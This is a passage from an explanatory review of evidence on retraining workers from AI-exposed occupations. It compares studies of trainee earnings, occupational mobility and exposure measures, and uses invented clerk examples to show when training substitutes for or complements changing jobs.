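The index also leaves out people who found no work, because it needs a wage and an occupation for both periods. Only 7.6% of the training records and 0.7% of the others had enough information. Among these, 61% of people with training had a positive score, compared with 58% of those without. This 3-point gap is weak evidence of whether training worked, because the two groups started out so differently.

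Apprenticeships and courses designed with a particular employer did better, with 71% of participants scoring above zero. Jacobs and Canedy recommend more of both. That makes sense if the aim is paid work, since an apprentice has an employer from the start. But apprentices' scores for routine work did not change on average, so their gains came entirely from higher pay. Employers may also have accepted the applicants most likely to do well.

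### Trainees from jobs exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using records from the same programme. They compared each trainee with a similar person who received only job-search help, so that a general recovery in earnings would appear in both groups. Each pair had to have left the programme in the same year and come from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. They were also similar in age, education, location and receipt of benefits.

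Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations, who had earned about $11,000 a quarter before the programme, earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches in the nine months after it. The gain was about a third larger for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the programme, even though the researchers hadn't matched them on earnings. This makes it less likely that the gains reflect an Ashenfelter dip, a temporary fall in earnings before training that would have reversed anyway.

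Caseworkers decide who gets training. Hyman and colleagues regard this decision as partly random, but caseworkers may well choose people who seem determined to finish. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in all three quarters before and all three after, though relaxing that requirement barely changed the estimates.

People who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all trainees from exposed occupations, which includes some who aimed for AI-intensive work. Using data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the return for trainees from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to courses in skills that complement AI.

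This may be compatible with Jacobs and Canedy, whose share of positive scores fell from 65% for people in the 2020 programme year to 48% in 2023, because their score compares people with their own past, while Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with other jobseekers. If inflation or a weaker recovery held back everyone's pay after 2021, fewer people would score above zero even if training became more valuable. Jacobs and Canedy also report that randomised trials of older US programmes found no significant gains in employment or earnings, which is a reason for caution about the $3,000 figure.

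The two studies also measure exposure differently. Jacobs and Canedy measure it by routine work, the kind that conventional software and machines could take over. They acknowledge that someone who leaves routine work may become more exposed to AI. A cashier who retrains as a junior analyst would count as safer in their index but more exposed to AI in Hyman and colleagues' data. Falck and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, since it treats complex problem-solving as protection.

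Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25% to 40% of occupations, the average trainee moves to work that is better paid and more AI-intensive. People leaving legal jobs, many of them paralegals, ranked highest. Most displaced cashiers and office clerks probably lack the background for such a move.

### Why the next job may be no safer

If much of the benefit of training comes from moving to another occupation, workers might do just as well by moving without a course. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) uses a model of the US labour market to calculate that changing occupation lets workers recover only about 20% of the wages they would otherwise lose to automation and AI.

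In the model, each occupation requires a mix of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and people move more easily between occupations with a similar mix. Fan derived the mix from about 200 official descriptors of each occupation. He then asked GPT-4o whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks, and whether machines without AI could. Based on its answers, each technology could do roughly a third of the tasks, but the two affected different jobs. Economists and market researchers scored 86% for AI and 31% for machines without AI, while sewing machine operators scored 2% and 51%.

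Both technologies affect groups of occupations that require similar skills, which leaves workers with few good alternatives. In an invented example, a clerk earns €3,000 a month until software reduces the pay for that work to €2,400. Moving to payroll administration, which pays €2,900, would recover €500 of the €600 loss. But the same software also handles payroll, so pay there falls to €2,500 and the move recovers only €100. Nursing pay hasn't changed, but the clerk doesn't have the skills to work as a nurse.

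Fan used changes in employment and pay since 1980 to estimate how readily people move between occupations. If all occupations were equally easy to switch between, a 1% fall in an occupation's relative pay would reduce its employment by about 3%. Once the model allows for skills, the figure is only about 1% for moves that rely on a different kind of skill. Averaging easy and difficult moves therefore overstates workers' mobility when the easy moves lead to other exposed jobs. Fan calculates that this clustering of exposed jobs reduces mobility by a third.

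The 20% comes from a version of the model that compares two settled states of the economy. In a version that follows people over time, changing occupation offset about half of the wage losses from automation that spread over decades. In a scenario where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, it offsets only about a third. Both figures depend on the model, and the AI figure also depends on GPT-4o's assessment of what AI can do. These calculations leave out training, so they show what workers can recover with the skills they already have.

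del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, study unemployment instead of wages. They built a network of 464 US occupations from the moves people actually made between 2010 and 2017, then simulated a shift in demand from automatable to safer jobs. The limits on who can move where raised unemployment by roughly 25% compared with a labour market where anyone could move anywhere.

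Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same estimated automation risk, 72%. In the simulation, long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides, because the two groups can move into different occupations. Automation can also hurt people whose own jobs face little risk, such as childcare workers, because many displaced workers could do those jobs and may compete for them. The simulation holds wages and the links between occupations fixed, though both could change as workers and firms respond. A course that qualified dispatchers for a growing occupation would, in effect, add a link between the two occupations.

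Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 6.1 million US workers, or 4.2% of their sample, in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and where people would have difficulty adapting. Most do clerical and administrative work. If they lose their jobs, moving to a similar job elsewhere may not help for long.

### Staying or leaving

Whether training encourages people to change occupation depends on what they learn. Suppose an office automates its bookkeeping, and a clerk can either stay in tax work or switch to another occupation. The table gives the clerk's monthly pay in each case.

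| Invented clerk | Stays in tax work | Changes occupation | Gain from changing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | €2,700 | €2,500 | −€200 |
| Course in the office's new software | €3,000 | €2,500 | −€500 |
| Nursing qualification | €2,700 | €3,300 | +€600 |

The software course makes staying more attractive, so it is a substitute for moving. The nursing qualification is useful to the clerk only after a move, and moving without it costs the clerk money, so the qualification and the move are complements. A course in tax law falls in between. It makes the clerk more valuable in tax work generally, so it can help with a move to another office, which is why firms worry about paying for it.

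In the German data that Falck and colleagues used, people who had trained in 2014 were neither more nor less likely than others to have changed occupation between 2012 and 2015. Opposite effects could be cancelling out. For example, learning a firm's software might lower the share of workers who change occupation from 10% to 5%, while gaining a new qualification might raise it to 15%. If equal numbers of workers did each, the average for trained workers would still be 10%. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because some of these people changed occupation before they trained.

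In the same data, training was associated with a fall in automation risk of 6 points, and changing occupation with a fall of 2.6 points. Falck and colleagues conclude that training is more than twice as effective. That conclusion is too strong, because their estimate for training fell to 1.5 points when they compared the same people over time. Some people also change occupation because they were dismissed and had little choice, so the average result of a change is a poor guide to what a well-chosen one would do.

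Training may also keep workers at their firm at first and help them leave later. In Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg's study of West German firms, the additional upward moves were mostly within the firm at first and later mostly to other firms, though we can't tell which workers had taken a course. The US results are better evidence that training and mobility can support each other, because trainees from exposed jobs gained most in the years when more of them moved to less exposed jobs.

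A tax clerk whose office still needs clerks, but for different tasks, can reasonably stay and learn the new software. But if tax offices everywhere need fewer clerks, the software course may only delay a job change, and the clerk will probably need a qualification for work the software can't do.
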